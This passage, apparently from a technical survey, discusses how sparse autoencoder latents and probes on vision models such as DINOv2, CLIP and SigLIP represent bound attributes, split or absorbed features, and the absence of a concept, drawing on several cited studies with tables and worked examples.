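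A model could also give all the patches of an object the same identifier. These identifiers would be hard to find with an SAE, because they might be effectively random from one scene to the next, and then no fixed direction would have a meaning we could name.

A researcher can also build the object codes outside the model. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) passes patch vectors from a frozen DINOv2 to a slot attention module, where a fixed number of vectors called slots compete for the patches, typically over three rounds, so that each slot ideally describes one object. A researcher could then train an SAE on the slots and combine its latents with an ordinary AND within each slot. But the slot attention module needs its own training, its mistakes become binding mistakes, and the latents would describe the slots rather than DINOv2's activations.

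### What a single image vector contains

All of these solutions require the vision model to keep the binding information in some form. Evidence from CLIP at first suggested that it did not. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP matched an image to the correct caption, rather than one with the attributes swapped, 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three sets of computer-generated scenes. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that models that generate text about images also do much worse when several objects share attributes, and traced this to binding rather than basic recognition.

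Koishigarina and colleagues then left out the captions and trained linear probes on CLIP's image vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to extract information from a model whose weights stay fixed. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. The test scenes used pairings of colour and object that were absent from the training scenes. On CLEVR, a set of scenes with simple solid shapes, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time.

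A probe that knew only which two colours were present could pick one and be right about half the time, so the 12 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a version of CLIP to recognise attributes without binding them, and probes on its image vectors reached 66 per cent, well below the 96 per cent for ordinary CLIP. They also found that multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix raised caption matching on CLEVR from 58 to 95 per cent, so the image vectors already contained the binding, in a form that did not line up with the text.

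Probe accuracy fell from about 90 per cent with two objects to about 60 per cent in crowded scenes. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much binding remains in even more crowded scenes. Each image contained 18 objects, each with a different combination of colour and shape. To make an image, they chose six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared.

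On these images, the image-level AND does no better than answering "absent" every time. Even with perfect colour and shape latents, it marks 36 of the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes as present, when only 18 are. Both methods classify 46 combinations correctly, or 71.9 per cent.

Huang and colleagues define binding information as what a representation Z reveals about O, the list of which of the 64 objects are present. As a share of the total, it is

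β = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing Z, here 39.9 bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimate the remaining uncertainty from a probe's prediction error. A poor probe makes it look too large, so β is a cautious estimate. They also calculate a version that removes whatever follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present. The results for DINOv2-Large were:

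| Probe reads | Type of probe | Share of binding information | Share beyond colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS vector | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| CLS vector | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| CLS vector | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply activations together as well as add them. One version measured how strongly the CLS vector pointed in certain colour and shape directions, then multiplied the results. It used the same "red" weights for every red object, whatever its shape, and its error was only 2.4 bits higher than that of a probe with separate weights for every object. This multiplication works like an AND, but its inputs carry more information than a list of the colours and shapes present.

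A latent in a ReLU SAE computes its score by addition, as a linear probe does. The linear probes in this experiment learned from labels and also received the correct answers for objects earlier in the list, yet they recovered almost nothing beyond colours and shapes. A single ReLU latent on DINOv2's CLS vector is therefore unlikely to pick out red squares in scenes this crowded. Several latents together might do better, since the section on geometry showed that a group can express patterns that one flat boundary cannot.

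The result also depends on the scene. Huang and colleagues combined the CLS vector with the average of the patch vectors and raised the camera so that objects hid one another less. With both changes, the share beyond colours and shapes rose from 45.0 to 58.7 per cent on CLEVR. For colours of objects in photographs, the share was between 41.8 and 46.4 per cent across DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP.

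### What pooling removes

The patch vectors in Huang and colleagues' experiment contained nearly all of the binding information. Their probe weighted the patches before predicting whether an object was present, and when the object was present, the highest weight almost always fell on it. The 92.2 per cent result is therefore good evidence for reading patch by patch. It doesn't show that any single direction in DINOv2 represents "red square", because the probe could have located the object and combined its colour and shape itself.

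*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) directly compared pooled and selective reading, using a frozen SigLIP. Each image contained one target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target was a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, and the probe had to classify it as one of these six combinations. Some of the other objects had one of the three colours and others had one of the two shapes, but only the target had both.

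The main test closely resembles our two images. Michalkiewicz and colleagues swapped the target's colour, shape or both with those of another object. This changed the correct answer but kept the number of objects of each colour and each shape the same. A probe's answers counted as correct only if it was right both before and after the swap.

| What the probe reads | Right both times |
|---|---|
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% |
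| Average of all patch vectors | 3.5% |
| Patches weighted by a learned query | 93.5% |
| Patches at the target's known location | 99.3% |
| Guessing | 2.8% |

The learned query scored every patch and gave most weight to those likely to contain the target. It received no information about the target's location during training. When the target appeared alone, every method was right at least 99.6 per cent of the time, so the pooled vectors failed only when other objects were present.

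A short calculation explains part of the failure. If an edit changes M of an image's N patch vectors and leaves the others almost unchanged, the average vector moves by

change in average ≈ (M / N) × average change in the edited patches

SigLIP divided these images into 729 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The target was also 14 pixels wide, so it touched at most four patches. Changing it moves the average vector by about 0.5 per cent of the change in those patches. In the most crowded scenes, changing all the other objects while keeping the target fixed varied the average vector about 15 times as much as changing the target did. For the learned query, the ratio was about 0.3.

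The mistakes also suggest that the pooled probes relied on how many objects in the scene had each attribute. The average-vector probe's accuracy rose by 28.4 percentage points when the number of extra objects with the target's shape but the wrong colour increased from one to three. It fell by 24.9 points with the same increase in objects with the other target shape. The learned query's accuracy stayed between 97.2 and 98.6 per cent throughout.

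Binding explains only part of the gap. In another version, every object was black and the probe only had to determine whether the scene contained a circle or a triangle. The two pooled methods were right both times in 53.6 and 58.9 per cent of cases, compared with 93.7 per cent for the learned query and 25 per cent for guessing. Small targets are evidently hard to read from a pooled vector even without colours to match.

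The gap also appeared in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one image, such as the upper and the lower of two animals. Both answers were correct in 17.0 per cent of cases with a query based on the question, against about 4 per cent with the pooled vectors. Even with the objects' locations given, both were correct in only 33.0 per cent of cases, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

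Pooling the model's vectors can preserve binding that is lost when pooling SAE latents. If a patch vector contains a special component for "red square", some of that component remains in the average, which may be why Koishigarina and colleagues could read binding from CLIP's single image vector. Pooled "red" and "square" latents have no such component, so they lose the binding in our two images even when the objects are large and nothing else is in the scene.

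### Which patches belong together

Reading patch by patch still fails if "red" and "square" fire on different parts of the same object. The model may contain the information needed to link them. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025), a probe used the vectors of two patches from the same photograph to decide whether the patches belonged to the same object. For DINOv2-Large, it was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different".

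The other models did worse, with 84.2 per cent for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9 for CLIP and 76.3 for MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Since these are all vision transformers, the ability seems to depend on training, not just on architecture.

Quadratic probes again did better than linear ones. A linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. If a scene has two objects, two patches match when both or neither come from the first object. This is the pattern from the section on geometry that no weighted sum can produce. A latent that reads one patch at a time can't express the relation.

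Li and colleagues also looked at an image of two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the probe mostly grouped patches by individual object. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. An SAE on a late layer may therefore have latents that detect cars very well but little information about which car a patch belongs to.

To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch vector that the probe used and shuffled it among the patches. A separately trained classifier then outlined individual objects less well, with its score falling from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This is evidence that the information has some function, although they say they did not establish a causal link to performance on other tasks.

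With such a probe, we could relax the requirement that both latents fire on the same patch:

∃p, q (red(p) ∧ square(q) ∧ same-object(p, q))

Here p and q are patches. "Red" and "square" would come from the SAE, but "same-object" would come from the probe. A single wrong match by the probe could therefore join the colour of one object to the shape of another.

### Latents for objects and for their relation

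None of these experiments used an SAE. The construction-safety study, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, did use one, but for a spatial relation instead of colour and shape. Its main dataset has 355 pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same scene, excavator and worker, but the worker is near the excavator in one and far away in the other. As with our two images, you can't tell them apart from a list of what is present.

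The study compared linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with the best single latent of an SAE trained at the same layer. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What to detect | Layer | Linear probe | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Between the vision and language parts | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| Excavator | Late vision layer | 0.999 | 0.826 |
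| Worker near or far | Language layer 21 | 0.824 | 0.548 |

Individual latents tracked the worker and the excavator fairly well, but none tracked the distance between them much better than chance. The study concludes that the relation is spread over many latents. This is plausible, but the SAEs left 16 to 20 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the relation could be in that part. The comparison also favours the probe, which could combine thousands of neurons, while the SAE had to rely on one latent.

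On unedited photographs the probe's AUC fell to 0.521, so it may have learned something specific to the edited images. The probe also shows only that information about the distance was available to a trained classifier, and Qwen made little use of it. When asked whether the worker was in danger, Qwen answered "hazard" for 85 per cent of the near images and 76 per cent of the far ones, but for only 11 per cent of the same scenes without a worker. Its answers came close to an image-level AND of "worker" and "excavator".

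### From what a probe finds to what latents offer

A probe can succeed where a formula over latents fails, because it learns from labels and may do the combining itself. To find out where the binding gets lost, we could generate many scenes with two objects and pair each with a copy in which the objects have exchanged colours. The task is to say which scene in each pair contains the red square, so guessing is right half the time. We would then try the following, in order:

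1. Train a probe on the model's patch vectors. If it fails, the model may not carry the binding at that layer, or the probe may be too simple to read it.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstruction of those vectors. If it does worse, the SAE has discarded some of the binding.
3. Train another on the latents, patch by patch. If it does about as well as the probe on the reconstruction, the latents still contain the binding, though possibly in a form that only a trained classifier can use.
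4. Check whether "red" and "square" fire on the same patch. If this formula fails while the probe on the latents succeeds, look at where the two latents fire. They may be on different patches of the same square, or "red" may also be firing on the blue square.
5. Pool the latents and apply the same formula. With only attribute latents, it should do no better than guessing. If a composed "red square" latent succeeds after pooling, the SAE has stored the binding in a single latent.

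## OR: one attribute spread over several features

AND narrows a description, while OR widens it. In an SAE, something that looks like OR can arise in three different ways:

| What it is | Example | Latents involved |
|---|---|---|
| A category with varied members | One latent fires on flutes, oboes and bassoons | One |
| A group of unrelated things | One latent fires on flutes and lorries | One |
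| A divided attribute | One latent fires on striped fish, another on striped shirts | Several, joined by OR |

The woodwind latent and the flute-and-lorry latent each represent a whole group, and they differ only in whether its members have anything in common. "Striped" has no single latent in this example, so the OR exists only in the researcher's formula. That formula can join any latents, but a single ReLU latent can't represent every OR. If green lies between red and blue, for instance, a latent that fires on both red and blue must also fire on green.

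### A category or a coincidence

Olson and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to distinguish categories from coincidences. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains every ImageNet class on which the latent fires. They then calculated

coverage = classes on which the latent fires / ImageNet classes in that category

If a category has five classes and the latent fires on four of them, its coverage is 0.8. If the latent also fires on lorries, the smallest category that contains every class it fires on may be as broad as "man-made objects", which has hundreds of classes, and the coverage drops almost to zero.

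Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of an equal number of random directions and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 neurons. Latents that match a WordNet category this closely are therefore rare, at most about one in a thousand, but too common to be explained by chance. In layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class, which always gives a coverage of 1, or on many dissimilar classes. Latents that matched categories became more common in later layers.

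A latent's images may have something in common even when its coverage is low. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a latent seems to mix concepts depends on which concepts people have words for. They cite a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that this neuron detects a shape the two share, although it looks like "cat OR car".

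Scores based on how similar a latent's images are have the same weakness. A latent for "striped" fires on both zebras and shirts, so it can score low even though it tracks one attribute. The SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on image patches had average Monosemanticity Scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for earlier SAEs trained on whole-image vectors. But the SAE whose written explanations best predicted its latents' activations scored only 0.001.

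Some latents seem to fire on unrelated things. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) studied SAEs on a model that handles both images and text. In layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language. According to the paper, a latent for an object may also fire on unrelated patches that share low-level features with the object.

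Context can also produce an apparent OR. Klotz and colleagues looked for a "sports ball" latent in an SAE on photographs of everyday scenes. The four images that most strongly activated the best match were all about tennis, but one showed no ball. The latent probably tracks tennis, which would make it look like "ball OR racket OR court".

### Splitting and absorption as formulas

Feature splitting divides an attribute A among several latents. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the sets of inputs on which these latents fire, then

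A ≈ L₁ OR L₂ OR … OR L_r

Zhang and colleagues add that these sets should barely overlap, because an input in the overlap would activate several latents and make the code less sparse. Suppose 100 images show something striped, of which 50 show fish, 30 shirts and 20 awnings, and each group has its own latent. The fish latent alone has an F1 of 0.67 for "striped", while all three latents joined by OR have an F1 of 1. Joining them by AND would select nothing, because no two fire on the same image.

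Feature absorption leaves a general latent in place but with a gap in it. Suppose A is "bird" and B is "penguin", and the "bird" latent fails to fire on penguins because a "penguin" latent has taken them over. Then

"bird" latent = A AND NOT B

"penguin" latent = B

A = (A AND NOT B) OR B

Someone who looked only at the top images of the "bird" latent would see many kinds of bird and could easily miss that it means "bird AND NOT penguin". If 20 of 100 bird images show penguins, the "bird" latent alone detects birds with an F1 of 0.89, and combining it with the "penguin" latent by OR raises the F1 to 1.

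This repair works only if every image that activates the specific latent has the general attribute. If the "penguin" latent also fires on 20 pictures of people in dinner jackets, the OR has an F1 of 0.91, hardly better than the "bird" latent alone.

Zhang and colleagues found that absorption in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B was often this untidy. In one Top-K SAE, the latent for words starting with "s" missed 682 such tokens. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". About half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents did not begin with the relevant letter. Absorption could also involve many latents, which each covered about 1 per cent of the missed tokens and together covered 50 to 71 per cent. Recovering the letter would then take an OR of dozens of latents, each adding its own false positives.

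The gap was smaller in less sparse SAEs. As the number of active latents rose, the general latent fired on 41%, then 91%, then 99% of the tokens where the specific latent fired. In Top-K SAEs, the general latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but k other latents scored higher. Reading its score before the Top-K step would therefore probably recover much of the attribute without combining several latents with OR.

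### Choosing which latents to join

A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains more than 11 billion groups of three, so Klotz and colleagues build a group one latent at a time. Their method, fully-binary matching pursuit, starts from the true-or-false labels for one attribute and a record of which latents fire on which images. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of all the images that have the attribute. These are the images still to explain.
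2. Start with an empty group of latents and a prediction that selects no images.
3. Choose the latent whose firing best matches the images still to explain.
4. Remove the images on which this latent fires from the list (list AND NOT latent).
5. Add the images on which it fires to the prediction (prediction OR latent).
6. Compare the new prediction with the original labels. If its F1 has not risen, stop and leave this latent out. Otherwise, add the latent to the group and return to step 3, unless the group has reached its maximum size.

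Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 6. Latent P fires on images 1 to 3, Q on 4 and 5, and R on 6 to 9. If we use F1 to choose the latent in step 3, the method runs like this:

| Round | Still to explain | F1 of P, Q and R on these images | Chosen | Prediction | F1 of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.20 | P | 1–3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4–6 | 0, 0.80, 0.29 | Q | 1–5 | 0.91 |
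| 3 | 6 | 0, 0, 0.40 | R | 1–9 | 0.80 |

R would add image 6 but also three false positives, so the method stops and returns P OR Q. Step 4 removes the images that P already explains, so the method would not choose a duplicate of P in the second round. Ranking the latents by their individual scores instead could put both P and its duplicate at the top.

The choice of score in step 3 also matters. Suppose the dictionary also has a latent S that fires on images 1 to 11. Its F1 is 0.71, so the method would choose S first and then stop, because no other latent could improve the prediction. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Klotz and colleagues recommend F0.5, which favours precision and so penalizes false positives more. With F0.5, S scores 0.60 and P scores 0.83, so the method chooses P and then Q, and the prediction again reaches an F1 of 0.91. On the bird attributes, too, F1 gave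 a good first match but stopped improving earlier. Scores that favoured precision needed more latents but usually gave a better final match.

The method can only widen a prediction, so it can't fix one that is already too broad. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with "striped belly", which an SAE might split into a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly. But joining these two by OR selects every bird with stripes anywhere or a visible belly, whereas the attribute requires both in the same place. The same problem appeared with "orange upperparts", where three of the four top images showed birds that were orange underneath. Adding more latents by OR could not exclude them.

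### How well joined latents match the labels

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs. CUB contains birds annotated with 312 attributes, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained Top-K, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the summary vectors of CLIP and DINOv2. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents for a whole batch of images instead of for each image, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent.

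To allow for chance matches, they subtracted the F1 score that the same method achieved with an untrained SAE of the same size. On this adjusted score, groups of up to three latents did better than the best single latent for every SAE type, on both vision models and both datasets.

The adjusted F1 depended heavily on how the researchers chose the latents. For Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP and COCO, taking the ten latents with the best individual scores gave an adjusted F1 of 0.08 when there were 256 latents to choose from and 0.16 when there were 2,048. The step-by-step method, which could also choose up to ten, scored 0.34 and 0.40.

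Most attributes needed only a few latents. Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 latents for a Top-K SAE on the bird attributes, but half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. On average, adding more than three latents helped little.

In a dictionary of 256 latents, the top images for the single best "horse" latent showed three horses and a dog, while those for the joined latents showed four horses. With 2,048 latents, the top images from both methods included a dog and a bench. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the top images for the joined latents was correct, probably because the SAE had seen too few examples to learn a suitable latent.

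An established alternative to OR combines latents in a weighted sum, using the strength of their activations. On COCO, the weighted sum was competitive with OR in small and medium dictionaries. On the bird attributes, its adjusted F1 stayed near zero, so OR suits these true-or-false labels better.

Linear probes trained separately for each attribute on the original CLIP vectors matched the bird attributes much better than any of the SAEs did. The vectors therefore contain information that these groups of latents did not recover. The SAEs may have lost some of it, or recovering it may require combining latents with AND, NOT or weights.

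### Whether joined latents respond to an edit

To test whether joined latents track an attribute, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model, Flux2, to make pairs of pictures meant to differ in only one respect. In synCUB, the edited bird photographs mentioned earlier, they changed one attribute of the bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and kept its pose and background the same. In synCOCO, they removed one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects because the results often looked unrealistic.

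They kept 2,933 of 3,063 synCUB pairs, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 of 9,000 synCOCO pairs. They checked every synCOCO pair they kept by hand, but only the synCUB pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, they rejected about 11 per cent of a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs, so some faulty edits probably remain.

Their perturbation score, TAPAScore, counts a group as on if at least one of its latents fires. It measures two average changes:

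TAPAScore = change in the group for the added attribute − change in the group for the removed attribute

If the edit changes a solid breast to a spotted one, the "spotted" group should switch on, a change of 1, and the "solid" group should switch off, a change of −1. A perfect score is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, or 1 for synCOCO, where the edits add nothing. The score doesn't depend on which member of a group fires. A group switches off only when all of its active latents stop firing.

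With an untrained SAE or random activations, TAPAScore fell almost to zero, and the label-matching scores also fell clearly. The average Monosemanticity Score was almost the same for trained SAEs as for either control.

The table shows how dictionary size affected joined latents in SAEs on CLIP:

| SAE type | Dictionary size with the best match on birds | Response to edited birds | Response to removed objects |
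|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in dictionaries larger than about 1,024 |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Rises and falls with the match | Falls in dictionaries larger than about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Rises and falls with the match | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

On COCO, the match between latents and labels generally improved or levelled off as dictionaries grew, even where the response to removed objects fell. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving in larger dictionaries, but their response was weaker overall than that of the other types. With DINOv2, the response of Top-K SAEs to edited birds still fell in large dictionaries, but by less, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't always make latents respond less reliably, but latents that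 match the labels better don't necessarily respond well.

The Top-K result may occur because large dictionaries contain latents for individual species. If striped bellies are common in only three species, "species 1 OR species 2 OR species 3" could match "striped belly" quite well. But adding stripes to another bird's belly would not activate any of these latents. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a simple test would be to check which species activate the chosen latents.

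They also checked whether edits affected attributes that should have stayed the same. On average, the groups for these attributes switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. They consider these rates low, and the results do show that the latents don't all change at random. But at the synCUB rate, about two in ten unedited attributes of a bird would appear to change. Imperfect edits may account for some of these changes.

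### One object divided among its patches

These experiments used one vector per image. In SAEs trained on patches, holes in a latent's activation map can also split an attribute across several latents. Recovering a whole staircase, for example, then requires an OR over latents that may be unrelated to staircases elsewhere.

Mencattini and colleagues attribute the holes partly to a loss that ignores which patches are neighbours. In DINOv2, however, a patch's neighbours predict its activation vector better than the same number of patches taken at random from the same image. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a smooth part s, for content that extends over several patches, and a local part r, for edges and small details. It predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, then encodes whatever remains as the local part. For the smooth part, the loss includes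 a penalty proportional to

the sum of ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring patches i and j

The training loss now penalises activating a latent on one patch but not on the next. A separate term encourages contrast between the local parts of neighbouring patches, so that small details don't spread.

Spatial-SAE recovered the known concepts in synthetic data better than an ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 settings. The next table shows results for DINOv2 on ADE20K, the dataset with labelled pixels, with about 16 active latents per patch. For each kind of object or surface, Mencattini and colleagues expressed the best single latent's F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's.

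| SAE type | F1 relative to probe, ordinary | F1 relative to probe, spatial | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 57.5% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 41.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5% | 55.5% | 53.7% | 39.1% |

The score for Top-K SAEs rose from 15.5 to 25.9 on a measure of how much more similar the codes are within a labelled region than across its boundary. A language model that was not told which method had produced each latent also rated the spatial ones as more coherent.

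The spatial penalty makes reconstruction much worse, especially of fine detail. An ordinary Top-K SAE with eight active latents per patch and a spatial one with 64 both explained 61.1 per cent of the variance. At this equal level of reconstruction, the relative F1 score was 58.0 per cent for the ordinary SAE and 61.0 per cent for the spatial one, so the gain shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0. The spatial penalty is therefore most useful to someone who wants complete activation maps and can accept losing some of the original activation.

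*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* proposes a similar remedy, a training term that pushes a latent's activations to follow coherent regions of the image. It would be useful to compare this with filling the holes by joining an ordinary SAE's latents with OR, because that would leave the SAE's reconstruction unchanged.

### Several latents with nearly the same direction

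An attribute can also be spread over latents whose decoder directions are almost identical. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs on language models and counted two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Near-duplicates were most common among the dominant latents, which provide the largest average share of an input's total activation. In the typical SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

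Two near-duplicates can still fire on different inputs, because their encoder weights may differ. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding and illustrate it with colour:

colour = (colour AND context 1) OR (colour AND context 2) OR …

In this illustration, each latent adds the same colour direction but fires only in its own context. If one latent is inactive, the colour may still be present, because another latent may be active instead.

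Zhang and Wang's measured example concerns grammar. In an SAE on the language model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times, even though their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang then added each direction separately to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. The model's score for the next word "aim" rose by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

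Sharding and absorption produce different firing patterns. Sharded latents fire on largely separate inputs, as 21.5 per cent of the near-duplicate pairs did. In another 15.3 per cent, most inputs that activated one latent also activated the other, which is compatible with absorption. If vision SAEs behave similarly, a researcher could find candidates for joining without labels by searching for pairs of latents that have similar decoder directions but rarely fire together. This search would miss some candidates, since Bhalla and colleagues found that latents for the same attribute in Llama often had quite different directions.

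## NOT: features that respond to absence

We can sometimes infer "not red" from an inactive "red" latent, but then we are applying the NOT ourselves. The SAE represents an absence only if some latent fires because of that absence.

A latent can fire on pictures without red for two different reasons. In the eight pictures from the first section, every shape is red or blue, so a "blue" latent fires on exactly the pictures without red and has an F1 of 1 for "not red". But red has no effect on this latent. Another latent might fire on the same four pictures because red lowers its score. The eight pictures can't distinguish these two latents, but we can tell them apart by adding a small red square to a picture of a blue circle:

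| Latent | Activation on the blue circle | Activation after adding a red square | Relation to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 0 | 1 | Silent when red is missing |
| "Blue" | 1 | 1 | Fires where red happens to be missing |
| "Not red" | 1 | 0.2 | Red suppresses it (encoded absence) |

### Why a sparse code has little room for "not red"

An image patch shows a few things and lacks thousands of others. If red appears on 5 per cent of patches, a latent for "not red" fires on the other 95 per cent. If it and a latent for "red" both fire with strength 1, the "not red" latent adds 19 times as much to the L1 penalty. In the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues, about eight of 32,000 latents are active on each patch, so the average latent fires on 0.025 per cent of patches. A "not red" latent would fire about 3,800 times as often. Eight such latents, for eight equally rare attributes, would make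 up almost all of the active latents on a typical patch, leaving very few to represent what the patch shows.

An SAE can also avoid a "not red" latent when the vision model does represent the absence of red. Suppose the model adds a direction n to every patch without red and a direction r to every patch with red. The SAE from the first section has an offset b, which it adds to every reconstruction. It can put n into this offset and learn a single latent for the difference:

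patch = n + red × (r − n)

Here "red" is 1 or 0. If r and n are perpendicular and have length one, this latent fires with strength 1.41 on 5 per cent of patches, so its average L1 is 0.07. Separate latents for r and n would have an average L1 of 1. An L1 penalty therefore favours the single latent, and the dictionary would contain a "red" latent but no "not red" latent, even though the model has a direction for each. Failing to find a latent for an absence is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

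Fel and colleagues found three latents that fired on a large share of patches, always weakly. These latents tracked the patch's position in the image, so they don't look like general negations.

Opposites are easier to represent than negations. Because an SAE's activations can't be negative, one latent can't represent white with positive values and black with negative ones, so the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions. Fel and colleagues found such pairs for white and black shirts, vertical and horizontal lines, and a person on the left and a person on the right. But "black shirt" isn't the negation of "white shirt", since a green shirt is neither.

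Negation within a category is also compatible with sparsity. A latent for "square and not red" fires only on squares, so it fires no more often than a "square" latent. Feature absorption produces latents of this form, such as a "bird" latent that doesn't fire on penguins. If vision SAEs contain negation, we should therefore expect "X and not Y" much more often than "not Y" by itself.

### How a unit comes to encode an absence

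The most detailed study of this question concerns neurons. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without the concept

Everything else in the input has to stay the same. The definition is relative to that input, so a neuron may encode the absence of stripes in pictures of horses but not in pictures of shirts.

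A network can build such a neuron from two parts. It needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and it needs a source of positive activation for the concept to reduce. If another concept provides the positive activation, the result is "X and not Y". Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with a model of motion detection in fruit flies, which subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion:

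| Motion in the scene | Rightward | Leftward | Rightward − leftward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector responds to "rightward and not leftward". It helps a fly distinguish ordinary rightward motion from an approaching predator, whose growing outline spreads in several directions. When nothing moves, the detector stays at zero even though there is no leftward motion, because there is no rightward motion to activate it. If a fixed offset activated it instead, the detector would respond to "not leftward" in general and be active most of the time.

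Hesse and colleagues also showed that a network can learn this arrangement. They trained a two-layer network on 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 coloured pixels that were not green. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to classify each image by whether it had one. The network's neurons were grouped into channels, and the neurons in a channel all detect the same pattern at different positions. The trained network's "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that detected red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that detected green. Adding a green pixel lowered this output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average.

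Conversely, the model had learned to suppress the output for "green" in response to red pixels, even though the other pixels gave no information about whether a green one was present. A neuron can therefore encode an absence that doesn't help with the task.

### Why the usual methods miss it

The images that most strongly activate a unit encoding the absence of leftward motion show rightward motion and nothing moving left. Leftward motion suppresses the unit, but these images don't show that, so the unit looks like an ordinary detector of rightward motion.

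Attribution maps, which mark how much each part of an image raised or lowered a score, have a similar limitation. Researchers usually compute the map for a class on images of that class. If a classifier recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, maps computed on photographs of setters won't show this, because the photographs contain no spaniel's snout to mark.

Hesse and colleagues make a small change to each method. In non-target attribution, they compute the score for "Irish setter" on images of other classes and look for regions that lower it. For visualisation, they look for the images or patches that activate a neuron least. They have to use the neuron's value before the ReLU, because afterwards a suppressed neuron looks the same as one that wasn't activated.

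Neither method is proof on its own. Attribution maps are noisy, and a region with negative attribution may have no causal effect. Hesse and colleagues therefore also inserted the suspected concepts into images and checked that the activation fell.

### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

To measure how common encoded absence is, Hesse and colleagues examined the last layer before the classifier in three networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel or neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner. The table gives the average activation across all channels or neurons:

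| Network | Least activating patch | Random patch | No patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.98 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

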